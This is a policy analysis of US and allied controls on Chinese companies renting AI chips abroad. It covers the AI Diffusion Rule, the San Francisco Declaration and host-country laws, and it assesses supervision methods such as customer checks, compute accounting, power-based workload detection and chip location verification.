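The Netherlands and Japan have already matched one US chip control, which covers chipmaking machines. The US Bureau of Industry and Security first restricted sales of American chipmaking equipment to China on 7 October 2022, and its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) later expanded those rules. At first, Chinese factories could still buy from Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron and Nikon, and from ASML, the Dutch company that leads the market for lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

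The three governments reached an understanding in late January 2023. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect on 23 July, nine and a half months after the American ones, and new Dutch controls followed on 1 September. Chinese factories used the time to stock up. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third.

Common rules were easier to agree on because the Dutch and Japanese governments controlled most of the foreign supply and could both use existing law. The Netherlands relied on its right under EU rules to add national controls for public security, and Japan extended its list of controlled goods. Neither country named China as the target.

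The United States also had leverage, because many of the machines depend on American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended US law to more foreign-made equipment but exempted exports from a group of countries that included Japan and the Netherlands. Both governments could therefore keep deciding on export licences for their own companies.

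Allied countries would find it harder to agree on rules for renting chips than for exporting lithography machines, because only a few companies can build those machines, while anyone with enough money, electricity and chips can open a data centre. Malaysia, Indonesia, Japan, Norway, Iceland and several other countries would all have to act, and the first to do so would lose customers to the rest. Most would also need new legal powers, and an EU ban like the one on rentals to Russian companies would need the agreement of all member states.

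The Dutch government now resists tighter controls even on chipmaking machines. In November 2026 it rejected the MATCH Act, a bipartisan US bill that would give allies 150 days to match tighter American controls, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government considers the bill's control over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners. IO+ puts China's share of ASML's revenue at 33%.

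### Chips on conditions: the AI Diffusion Rule

The United States can also attach terms to the chips themselves, without waiting for allies to legislate. The fullest plan for this, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the country (Mondaq, 2025).

| Group | Examples | Terms |
|---|---|---|
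| 18 close allies and partners | Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Britain | No licence needed for most buyers |
| Most other countries | Malaysia, Singapore, the UAE, Poland | Presumption of approval up to a national cap |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | China, Russia, Iran | Presumption of denial |

The national cap was 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027 combined:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

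A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with the United States on matters such as export controls and technology security.

Data-centre operators could also apply for approved status, which let them import chips outside the national caps. Operators from the United States or a close ally could get "universal" approval to build in most of the world. Each had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country, such as Malaysia. Companies from other countries could get "national" approval for specified locations, up to a specified size. Both kinds of operator had to report to BIS and accept limits on what they did with the chips.

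The rule would have affected rentals mainly by keeping chips out of Southeast Asia. In the first ten months of 2026, Johor and Batam added seven times as much computing power as the rule's combined three-year caps for Malaysia and Indonesia. Approved operators could have supplied some of that computing power, but only under conditions set by BIS.

Chinese companies could have kept renting chips in Norway and Japan, which were exempt. But they might have needed a licence to take the trained models home, because the rule also covered the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations, including some trained abroad on US-controlled chips. Running at 40% of their theoretical 8-bit speed, ByteDance's 2,304 B200s in Norway would need about nine months to perform that many operations. Models with published weights were exempt, and these include many leading Chinese models.

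Governments in the middle group objected to their status. Ten of the EU's 27 members were exempt, although the EU is a single market. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, responded that the United States would benefit from selling chips to the whole EU without limits. Nvidia argued that the rule would weaken American competitiveness without improving security. Microsoft wanted BIS to keep the security standards for data centres but drop the caps, and warned that countries unsure of American supply would turn to China.

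BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The Trump administration preferred deals with individual governments, such as those in the Gulf.

When BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, it also abolished the approval programme for data centres, according to Holland & Knight. An operator in Malaysia with a good compliance record can no longer earn a standing approval, and its suppliers have to apply for ordinary licences. Operators have therefore lost one of the better incentives to accept supervision.

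### Threats against host countries

In the summary of the November rule, BIS warns that countries which "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, and a lower status in the US export control system, and that the foreign companies involved could face penalties. The summary does not define toleration, so a government that lacks the staff to check its data centres may not know whether it is at risk.

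The threats would affect some countries more than others. Norway and Japan could lose their place in BIS's group of close partners, whose members can receive AI chips without a destination-based licence. Malaysia was never in that group and has needed licences since 19 November, so import restrictions would be the greater threat to it. Its economy grew 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026, helped by record exports of AI-related products.

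US pressure has probably worked on Malaysia before. In July 2025 the US government sent it a letter setting a 25% tariff and warning about goods that pass through third countries. Later that month Malaysia introduced permits for American AI chips. An analyst quoted in Wong's *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* thought the trade ministry was trying to avoid becoming a target of US export controls.

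President Trump's threat of 20 November is less likely to help. He said that American companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built data centres abroad, because otherwise "China will take all of them", according to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. He named a proposed data centre in Finland as one the administration would not allow, according to Mollman (2026) in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) reports that he had not yet discussed the idea with officials and gave no tax rate, timetable or legal basis.

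American companies would owe the tax whoever their customers were, so Finland could not avoid it by banning Chinese tenants. It would also discourage the American-owned data centres that the November rule favours in Southeast Asia and Brazil.

### The San Francisco Declaration

The closest thing to a common allied position is the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, which ten governments signed on 15 November 2026. They are the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. All belong to Pax Silica, an initiative that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains, from minerals to computing infrastructure.

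The full text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), consists mostly of principles and two broad definitions. "Sensitive technologies" are goods, software and knowledge that would give hostile actors a military, intelligence or economic advantage, or whose "unauthorized transfer or misuse" could endanger the signatories. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, energy and communications networks, and digital platforms. The governments call protecting both a "shared endeavor".

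The text does not mention remote access, cloud providers or customer checks, and it sets no licence requirement, deadline or penalty. A diplomat could argue that training a Chinese model on rented chips is "misuse", but the signatories reaffirm cooperation on enforcing their "respective policies", so a country with no policy on rental has nothing to enforce.

They also plan five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure trade hubs, and AI security and resilience. The last would be the natural place to discuss chip rental. At the signing retreat, officials talked about what the groups could deliver over the next six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026).

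Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission were due to sign the following week, according to The Tribune's *India joins US-led declaration to safeguard AI supply chains*, which cites the Financial Times. All four had joined Pax Silica by June, but none had publicly signed the declaration by early December. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), published on 3 December, still reports ten signatories, though its dateline is 17 November.

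Of the countries where Chinese companies are known or alleged to rent many chips, only Japan has signed. Norway belongs to Pax Silica but not to the group of ten. Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand were not among Pax Silica's 24 members in June, and Malaysia and Indonesia have joined a rival organisation that China launched in July, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*. Brazil has joined it too, so three of the five countries on BIS's new licence list belong to China's group. Britain's signature could matter more, because a British law could also cover Nscale's data centres abroad.

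Signing has not stopped these governments from seeking cooperation with China on AI. Within days of signing, Australia agreed to an official dialogue with China on AI safety, and Singapore's prime minister promoted cooperation with China on AI in healthcare and manufacturing. Jacob Helberg, the US official who runs Pax Silica, had told its members in June that governments should not see AI mainly "through the lens of restriction", as The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports. The initiative is therefore unlikely to produce strict common controls.

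### Malaysia, Singapore and Japan

Malaysia hosts most of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, so its rules matter more than any other host's. Since July 2025, an anti-smuggling rule has required companies to get a permit to send American AI chips out of the country, but not to bring them in, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, wants restricted chips to stay in Malaysia for domestic use, and a chip in Johor meets that aim even if its user is in Beijing. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that Johari said there was no obvious law under which to investigate Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary if it bought chips for use in its data centres.

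The government is also preparing a law that would require operators to report their chip imports, electricity use, locations and largest customers. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) adds that the requirement would cover only chips subject to US export controls, and that the government expects to introduce a data-centre bill in parliament in 2027. The bill will probably come after 17 February, the US deadline for licensing existing rentals.

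Electricity figures would be a poor substitute for an inspection because they wouldn't show who was using the chips, and the same amount of power can supply different amounts of computing. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* notes that an H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, though neither necessarily draws its full rating. At those ratings, one megawatt could supply about 1,430 H100s, with an aggregate TPP of 22.6 million, or 1,000 B200s, with 36 million.

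Malaysia knows very little about its data centres. On 1 December Johari told parliament that "we do not even know who is importing these chips", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*, and asked the United States for a list of the buyers. BIS should soon have much of this information, because suppliers must now apply for a licence or file monthly reports for chips going to Malaysia. US law generally keeps licence applications confidential, but the Commerce Secretary can release them in the national interest. Sharing the names would be an easy first step that would not require Malaysia to accept the whole American rule.

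Malaysia has gone further with a few companies that the United States recently blacklisted. It has promised to tell data centres not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The US Entity List mainly restricts the supply of goods, software and technology, so a Malaysian ban on services would in one respect be stricter than the American one. The ban would not cover ByteDance or other customers that are not on the list.

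Singapore expects companies in the country to take account of foreign export controls that apply to them, but it does not consider itself legally bound to enforce another country's unilateral rules. In 2025 its prosecutors used fraud law instead, charging three men with lying to server suppliers about who would receive the equipment. A fraud charge of this kind requires a false statement, and a tenant that is open about being Chinese has no reason to make one. In November 2026 Singaporean authorities complained that they had received "limited information or assistance" from the United States in their 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies.

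Japan controls exports of goods and transfers of technology, much as European countries do, but has no publicly known rule specifically on renting compute. It may still be the best candidate to adopt one first, because it has matched a US control before, it signed the declaration, and Tencent's lease near Osaka gives it a concrete case to consider.

### Why allies might refuse

Revenue is the most immediate reason. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, calculated that the US restrictions could reduce the country's growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case, in which operations stop for six months and builders postpone a quarter of their current projects. The national cost looks bearable, but a company that built a site for one Chinese tenant could lose nearly everything.

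Governments also fear Chinese retaliation. In late November the EU dropped a cybersecurity bill's measure that would have let it designate an entire country as a threat. Clubic's *L’UE renonce à désigner la Chine comme menace cyber* attributes the decision to fear of Chinese trade retaliation. An EU law against renting chips to Chinese companies would similarly label China's largest technology groups as security risks.

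The sovereignty objection is harder for the United States to answer. France has described Pax Silica as an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Euronews. European officials also have a recent reason to worry about dependence, since users in Europe lost access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 when the company shut them off after the Commerce Department's letter. Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reports that Virkkunen responded that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and called for more technological independence. In December the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, cited restrictions by both the United States and China as a reason to invest where Europe is most dependent, according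 to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026).

The US government replies that it wants other countries to use American technology for legitimate business, and that the rule only stops restricted companies from remotely using chips they aren't allowed to buy. Helberg argues that responsibility for security must be shared because a chip's design, the machines used to make it and the ports it passes through can all be in different countries. Still, allies that lost access to American models in June have reason to ask what the next restriction will cover. Their own laws would at least let them decide which customers to refuse.

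### When two laws conflict

Another government could forbid a data centre to obey the American rule, which could be worse for the data centre than losing a customer. The EU's Blocking Statute, Regulation 2271/96, was written for such conflicts. It forbids EU companies to comply with certain foreign laws, lets them recover damages those laws cause, and prevents EU courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously harm its interests or the EU's.

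The statute applies only to the laws in its annex, which are US sanctions on Cuba and Iran. The November 2026 rule is not among them, so a French provider may currently turn away a Chinese customer to satisfy BIS. The Commission could add the rule by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The Commission seems unlikely to do this while it is working with the United States through Pax Silica. Norway is outside the EU, so the statute would not directly bind Nscale's Norwegian subsidiary even if the rule were added.

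Britain has a similar power under the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980. It used the act during the Soviet pipeline dispute of 1982 to order four companies to ignore the American controls. The United States lifted the controls that November.

China's laws fit the situation more closely. Its commerce ministry's 2021 rules cover foreign measures that unjustifiably stop Chinese companies from doing normal business with third countries, and a ByteDance lease in Malaysia is that kind of business. The ministry can order people not to comply with such a measure, and a Chinese company can then sue anyone who complies anyway. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, also from 2021, forbids any organisation to help carry out "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese companies, and lets those companies sue without an order. ByteDance could argue that a rule based on where a customer has its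 headquarters is discriminatory. No such order or lawsuit over the November rule had become public by early December.

The effect would depend on what assets an operator has in China. A Chinese court could seize the assets of a cloud provider with offices in Shanghai, but it would have little power over a Malaysian company whose only property is in Johor. That company is more likely to face a breach-of-contract claim from its Chinese tenant. Whether the US rule would excuse the breach depends on the wording of the lease.

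## Supervised rental: checking who uses the chips and for what

A government could allow Chinese companies to rent chips on condition that the provider checks who the customers are and what they use the chips for, and cuts off those that break the terms. The United States could do this under the law in force since 19 November 2026, because BIS decides case by case whether to license large rentals to restricted companies and can attach conditions to a licence. Most proposals for supervision date from before these rentals needed a licence.

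### Renting compared with selling

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) argues that renting gives a government more control than selling. A seller cannot take chips back or control what the buyer does with them, but a cloud provider can see how much computing a customer uses and shut off access at any time. Egan and Heim advise against a blanket ban on rentals because they expect American companies would lose market share while Chinese companies developed their own technology or rented elsewhere.

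BIS's January 2026 rule on selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China shows how hard it is to supervise chips after a sale. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000, if they are exported directly from the United States. According to Baker McKenzie, exporters have to certify, among other things, that:

- the total computing power of the product they ship to China and Macau is no more than half of what they ship to customers in the United States
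- the recipient will screen remote users and keep out prohibited ones, such as military users and companies on the Entity List
- a recipient that rents out the chips will not pass on model weights trained on them to anyone the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees.

The exporter must also list remote users who are in China, Macau or six other countries, or whose parent companies are based there. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export.

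Most of these safeguards would work better in a rental, because a company outside China would apply them.

| | H200s sold to a company in China | Chips rented to the same company abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Power of each chip | TPP below 21,000 | No fixed limit; a B200 has 36,000 |
| Who screens remote users | The buyer in China | The provider outside China |
| Evidence of how much the customer uses | The buyer's own records | The provider's billing records |
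| Response to a breach | BIS can refuse further licences | The provider can also close the account |
| How long the customer has the chips | Until they fail or become obsolete | Until the lease ends |

In the January rule, BIS kept the presumption of denial for sales to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. On paper, a Chinese company therefore had a better chance of importing H200s to Shanghai than of buying them for a data centre in Singapore, even though US officials could inspect them more easily in Singapore.

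There is little evidence on whether the safeguards work. Eastland reports that Nvidia said in November that it had stopped selling licensed H200s. *Nvidia Faces Intensified Congressional Scrutiny Over AI Chip Exports to China* (Seattle Chinese Times, 2026) reports that Nvidia had also consulted Alibaba and ByteDance about the proposed licence requirements, though it is unclear whether their advice affected the final terms.

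### The case for refusing

A provider can cut off a customer's access to chips, but it cannot take back a model trained on them once the customer has downloaded the weights. Closing the account then only prevents the next training run. The threat of a cut-off is stronger against a company that runs a finished model for the public, because that company needs computing power every day, though it could move the model to other chips if it had them.

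Customers and providers can also deceive inspectors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the indictment of three men connected with the server maker Supermicro. US prosecutors allege that they smuggled servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas that had copied labels and serial numbers. During an inspection, one of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm. If people can fake servers, they can probably fake a customer's paperwork too.

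Long contracts make a cut-off less likely. Many Chinese leases in Southeast Asia run for five to seven years, and a provider that built a site for one such customer may go bankrupt if it closes the account. Its bank and the host government would also have reasons to object. The US government could still order the cut-off, but the customer might reasonably doubt that it would.

Supporters of rental argue that a ban would push customers towards Chinese chips. Nvidia made a similar point when reporters asked about its own limits on Chinese business, saying that if the world's clouds rely on foreign-made chips, other countries will build the models and applications too (Yeni Şafak, *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*). The argument is weak for the next year or so, because Chinese chipmakers cannot meet demand even at home. It may become stronger later, but the Chinese government already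 requires technology companies to use more domestic chips (Tan, 2026, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*). Continued rental might therefore slow the move to Chinese chips without preventing it.

Tan adds that US intelligence agencies could learn from rentals how advanced Chinese developers are, because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets them collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. But Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centres in third countries for this reason. The agencies would learn least from foreign-owned providers, such as Nscale and Datasection.

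On balance, renting chips under supervision is safer than selling them, but not clearly safer than refusing to do either. Supervision might be enough if the government fears that China's military could take over a stock of chips, but not if it fears that a Chinese company will train a better model.

### Who is the customer?

Identity checks, often called know-your-customer checks, come from banking. Egan and Heim would apply them only to customers renting more than a threshold amount of computing, so that a university renting ten chips would face no extra paperwork. Providers would verify these customers, keep records and report any customer that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. BIS could then bar companies on the Entity List from renting above the threshold.

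Providers already collect much of the information they would need. Heim and colleagues list names, payment details, identity documents, internet addresses and the times when customers log in. A customer can falsify much of this. But because few customers rent thousands of chips, a provider could investigate each of these more thoroughly, as banks do with risky clients. For example, it might commission a report on the people who ultimately own the company renting the chips.

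These checks can establish which company signed the contract and, with some work, who owns it. They are less useful for finding out who later uses the chips. A real Singaporean company with Singaporean owners would pass, even if it planned to train models for a laboratory in Beijing. Avellar and Grunewald rate the checks as moderately effective but warn that they cannot monitor customers after the sale. They suggest that BIS set up an accreditation scheme, which does not exist yet, for independent auditors who could examine how much capacity a provider has given each customer.

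Identity checks also raise privacy problems. A European provider that sends customers' passports and login records to the US government would have to comply with EU data protection law. Heim and colleagues recommend common standards across countries. Customer lists are trade secrets, so operators may be more willing to show them to an auditor than to a chip supplier that also sells to their competitors.

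### The January 2024 proposal

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. Providers would have had to report foreign customers that trained highly capable models. They would also have had to make sure that their foreign resellers checked customers' identities. Otherwise, a Chinese company could have used an American cloud through a reseller without the provider learning its name.

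The department has apparently never put the proposal into force. A ChinaTalk article was still calling for it to do so in April 2026, and no final rule is known to have followed. In January 2025, President Trump also revoked the executive order that was the original basis for the duty to report training runs.

Even if the department had adopted the proposal, it would not have covered Nscale in Norway or Datasection in Japan, which are not American and were not reselling an American cloud. A Chinese company that did not want to answer Microsoft's questions could have rented the same kind of Nvidia chips from either one. American providers would have lost the business, and the US government would no longer have been able to monitor the customer. Honest customers might also have switched providers to avoid the paperwork or keep their plans confidential.

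The November 2026 rule partly fills this gap by making chip suppliers ask foreign data centres how they check their customers' ownership. But it does not require foreign providers to report training runs.

### How much computing did the customer use?

A provider can use a customer's bill to calculate the most computing the customer could have done, without looking at any code or data. It multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the rental time. Heim and colleagues call this "compute accounting". Measurements from the chips give a more accurate figure, because rented chips rarely run at full speed.

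The difficult part is choosing a threshold. The executive order that Trump revoked required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. Take the 2.8 million chip-hours behind DeepSeek's V3 model. Even at the chips' full theoretical 8-bit speed, which matches the H100's, they give:

2,800,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 1,979 trillion operations a second ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations

The result is a fifth of the threshold, so nobody would have had to report one of the best-known Chinese models of its time. Egan and Heim recommend reviewing the threshold regularly, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. A lower threshold would cover more of these models but also more ordinary research.

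A customer could also train part of a model with one provider and then continue with another, so that neither sees the whole run. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to look at how fast a customer computes as well as the total. A company that rents 20,000 chips for two weeks would attract attention even if it left before reaching the threshold. A regulator would still need reports from all the providers to add up the customer's use across them.

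These reports reveal less than an inspection of the customer's files, but they are still sensitive because a competitor could infer from a sudden increase in computing that a new model is coming. The risk is greatest when the provider also develops AI models, as Google and Microsoft do. Reporting directly to a regulator would keep the figures from other companies, though a Chinese customer may object just as much to the US government having them.

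### Training a model or running one?

Without reading a customer's data, a provider can often tell whether the customer trained one large model, trained many small ones or answered chatbot requests, because these jobs use the hardware in different ways. The total amount of computing is not enough to distinguish them.

According to Heim and colleagues, thousands of chips in a large training run work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the internet. A chatbot service constantly receives questions and sends answers. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that identified AI jobs on a research cluster with 95% accuracy, but they warn that a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the authorities. In such tests, the researchers had also mostly run the jobs themselves, which probably made the jobs more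 uniform than commercial work.

#### Measuring one chip

Software readings are only useful if the people who control the software are honest. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested a method that does not require such honesty. They clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings while it trained or ran 17 language models and did 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program distinguished training, running a model and other work with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not seen before. When they disguised training as other work, the disguises slowed the training by 28% to 69%, and an improved version of the program detected most of the disguises.

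An inspector could not easily do this for a whole data centre. The test covered a single chip, and the method requires physical access to the hardware and probably regular visits. Measurements this sensitive can also reveal trade secrets. Other researchers have used similar signals to reconstruct an AI model's design and even its weights.

#### Measuring a data centre

A slower meter on a building's power supply would be easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that looks for the rhythm of training in power use. The chips calculate together, which takes a lot of power, then exchange results, which takes less, and they repeat this about once a second. The program tracks this rhythm as it speeds up or slows down.

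In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. There are 288 five-minute periods in a day, so a data centre that followed the rules would set off about three alarms daily. The researchers therefore combined the evidence over 24 hours, which produced only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large hidden run.

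The best disguise tested escaped detection for a full day in 13% of runs. In a small experiment, however, training an equally good model with it took 93% more computing, which would nearly double the bill for a customer paying by the chip-hour.

These figures come from simulated power readings, and nobody has yet tested the method on a large data centre. Other repetitive work could also trigger an alarm, including some ways of running finished models in bulk, so a provider would need to investigate before closing anyone's account.

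#### What the chips are for

Power use and network traffic cannot show what a model is for. A run that trains a shopping assistant would probably look much like one that trains a model for military planning. The same problem affects the November 2026 rule's exception for recommendation systems, because companies also train those in repeated steps on many chips.

An inspector would have to examine the customer's code or data to establish what the chips are used for, and these are among the customer's most valuable secrets. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", in which protected hardware verifies what a program does, will one day let customers prove facts about their work without revealing the rest, but in 2024 they considered such detailed checks impossible without direct access to the customer's code or data. An easier method is to compare a customer's stated purpose with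 its known business, but Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as low. A company such as ByteDance could plausibly claim almost any commercial use of AI.

### Where are the chips?

Supervised rental only works if the chips stay with the provider. Their location can be checked by timing a signal. A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with a digital signature from a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the time between message and answer limits how far away the chip can be. If it answers after 0.79 milliseconds:

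½ × 0.00079 seconds × 200,000 km per second = 79 km

The time a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted server shows the maximum distance it should be from that server. The chip may be closer, because networks add delays. A slow answer proves little, since the chip could be far away or its owner could be delaying the signal. The method therefore needs trusted servers near the places where chips are supposed to be.

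Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (September 2025) reports a successful demonstration of location verification on H100s. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, later tested whether signal timing could locate rented machines without a secret key, when providers were not trying to deceive them. With 30 reference points, they could not distinguish the claimed site in Sofia from one in Reykjavik. With many more, they placed a B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and an older V100 within 270 kilometres.

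Someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key and use it to answer from another machine. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by tiny differences in its hardware instead of by a key, and in small tests they re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy. The timing method also cannot find chips that are in a warehouse or switched off. But it is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year.

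The check reveals only a rough location, so it has little effect on privacy. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version in which a chip could prove it was in a permitted area without revealing where.

Location checks mainly help detect smuggling. The incentive to smuggle is strong, since a rack of Nvidia B300s costs about $600,000 on the international market but reportedly sold for about $2.8 million in China in October 2026, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. The checks would not have revealed ByteDance's lease in Norway, because all 2,304 chips were where they were supposed to be.

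### Chip-security bills and Nvidia's tracking software

The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track where advanced AI chips are and notify the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Members of both parties introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable.

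Nvidia apparently told Congress something different in private. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said company representatives had told him they could certainly track the chips. Foster added that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The bill would accept inspections or sworn statements instead of signals. CSET concluded in September that the signal method was also the cheapest.

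The bill now has a good chance of becoming law because negotiators agreed to include it, along with two other chip measures, in the annual defence bill, which Congress has yet to pass. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on 3 December, Eastland reports. One of the other two measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would mainly give Congress more say over chip exports. The White House added its provisions on overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

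Nvidia has started to require similar checks. On 30 November it said some AI cloud providers outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The software covers more than 100,000 processors, a small share of the millions that chipmakers have sold.

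The software does not send its data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled chips by itself, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. On the day of Nvidia's announcement, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said that Blackwell servers reportedly found in Shanghai were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. Regular location checks might have shown much earlier that the servers were missing.

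### Nvidia's limit on Chinese customers

In the summer of 2026, before the new US rule, Nvidia began requiring that at least 51% of a cloud provider's services go to non-Chinese customers. Its sales staff communicated the requirement without putting it in any official document, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*, which cites the Financial Times. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report.

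Reports differ on what counts towards the limit. The Financial Times refers to services and TechRadar to revenue. According to Singh, in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*, CNBC reported that Nvidia would not sell to operators that rent more than half of their processors to Chinese companies. If Chinese customers pay more than others or rent newer chips, an operator could meet the limit on one measure and break it on another.

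The limit does little to restrict how much computing Chinese companies can rent in total. An operator with 100,000 chips could let them use 49,000, while one with 1,000 could offer only 490. The limit also does not address what the customers do with the chips. Its main benefit for supervision is that an operator with other customers can close a Chinese account without going out of business. But if chip sellers keep refusing to supply neoclouds that have any Chinese customers, those neoclouds will have no Chinese customers to supervise.

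### Who can cut the customer off?

The provider can easily close an account because it controls the machines. The weak point for the US government is a foreign provider that refuses to do so. BIS can threaten to cut off that provider's supply of new chips, but it cannot switch off the ones already installed.

The Chip Security Act would not change this. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a page supporting the bill, quotes a clause stating that the bill must not be read as requiring a "kill switch" or a mechanism that disables chips outside a permitted area. Nvidia has said it does not want kill switches in its chips, and foreign buyers would have good reason to avoid hardware that another government could turn off.

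Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027. Operators would need a licence to run advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before going online. If the law also applied abroad, the US government could withdraw the licence to stop a rental in Norway or Malaysia without the provider's help. A French company would then need continuing American permission to use chips it had already paid for, so other governments would probably object more strongly than they have objected to the existing controls.
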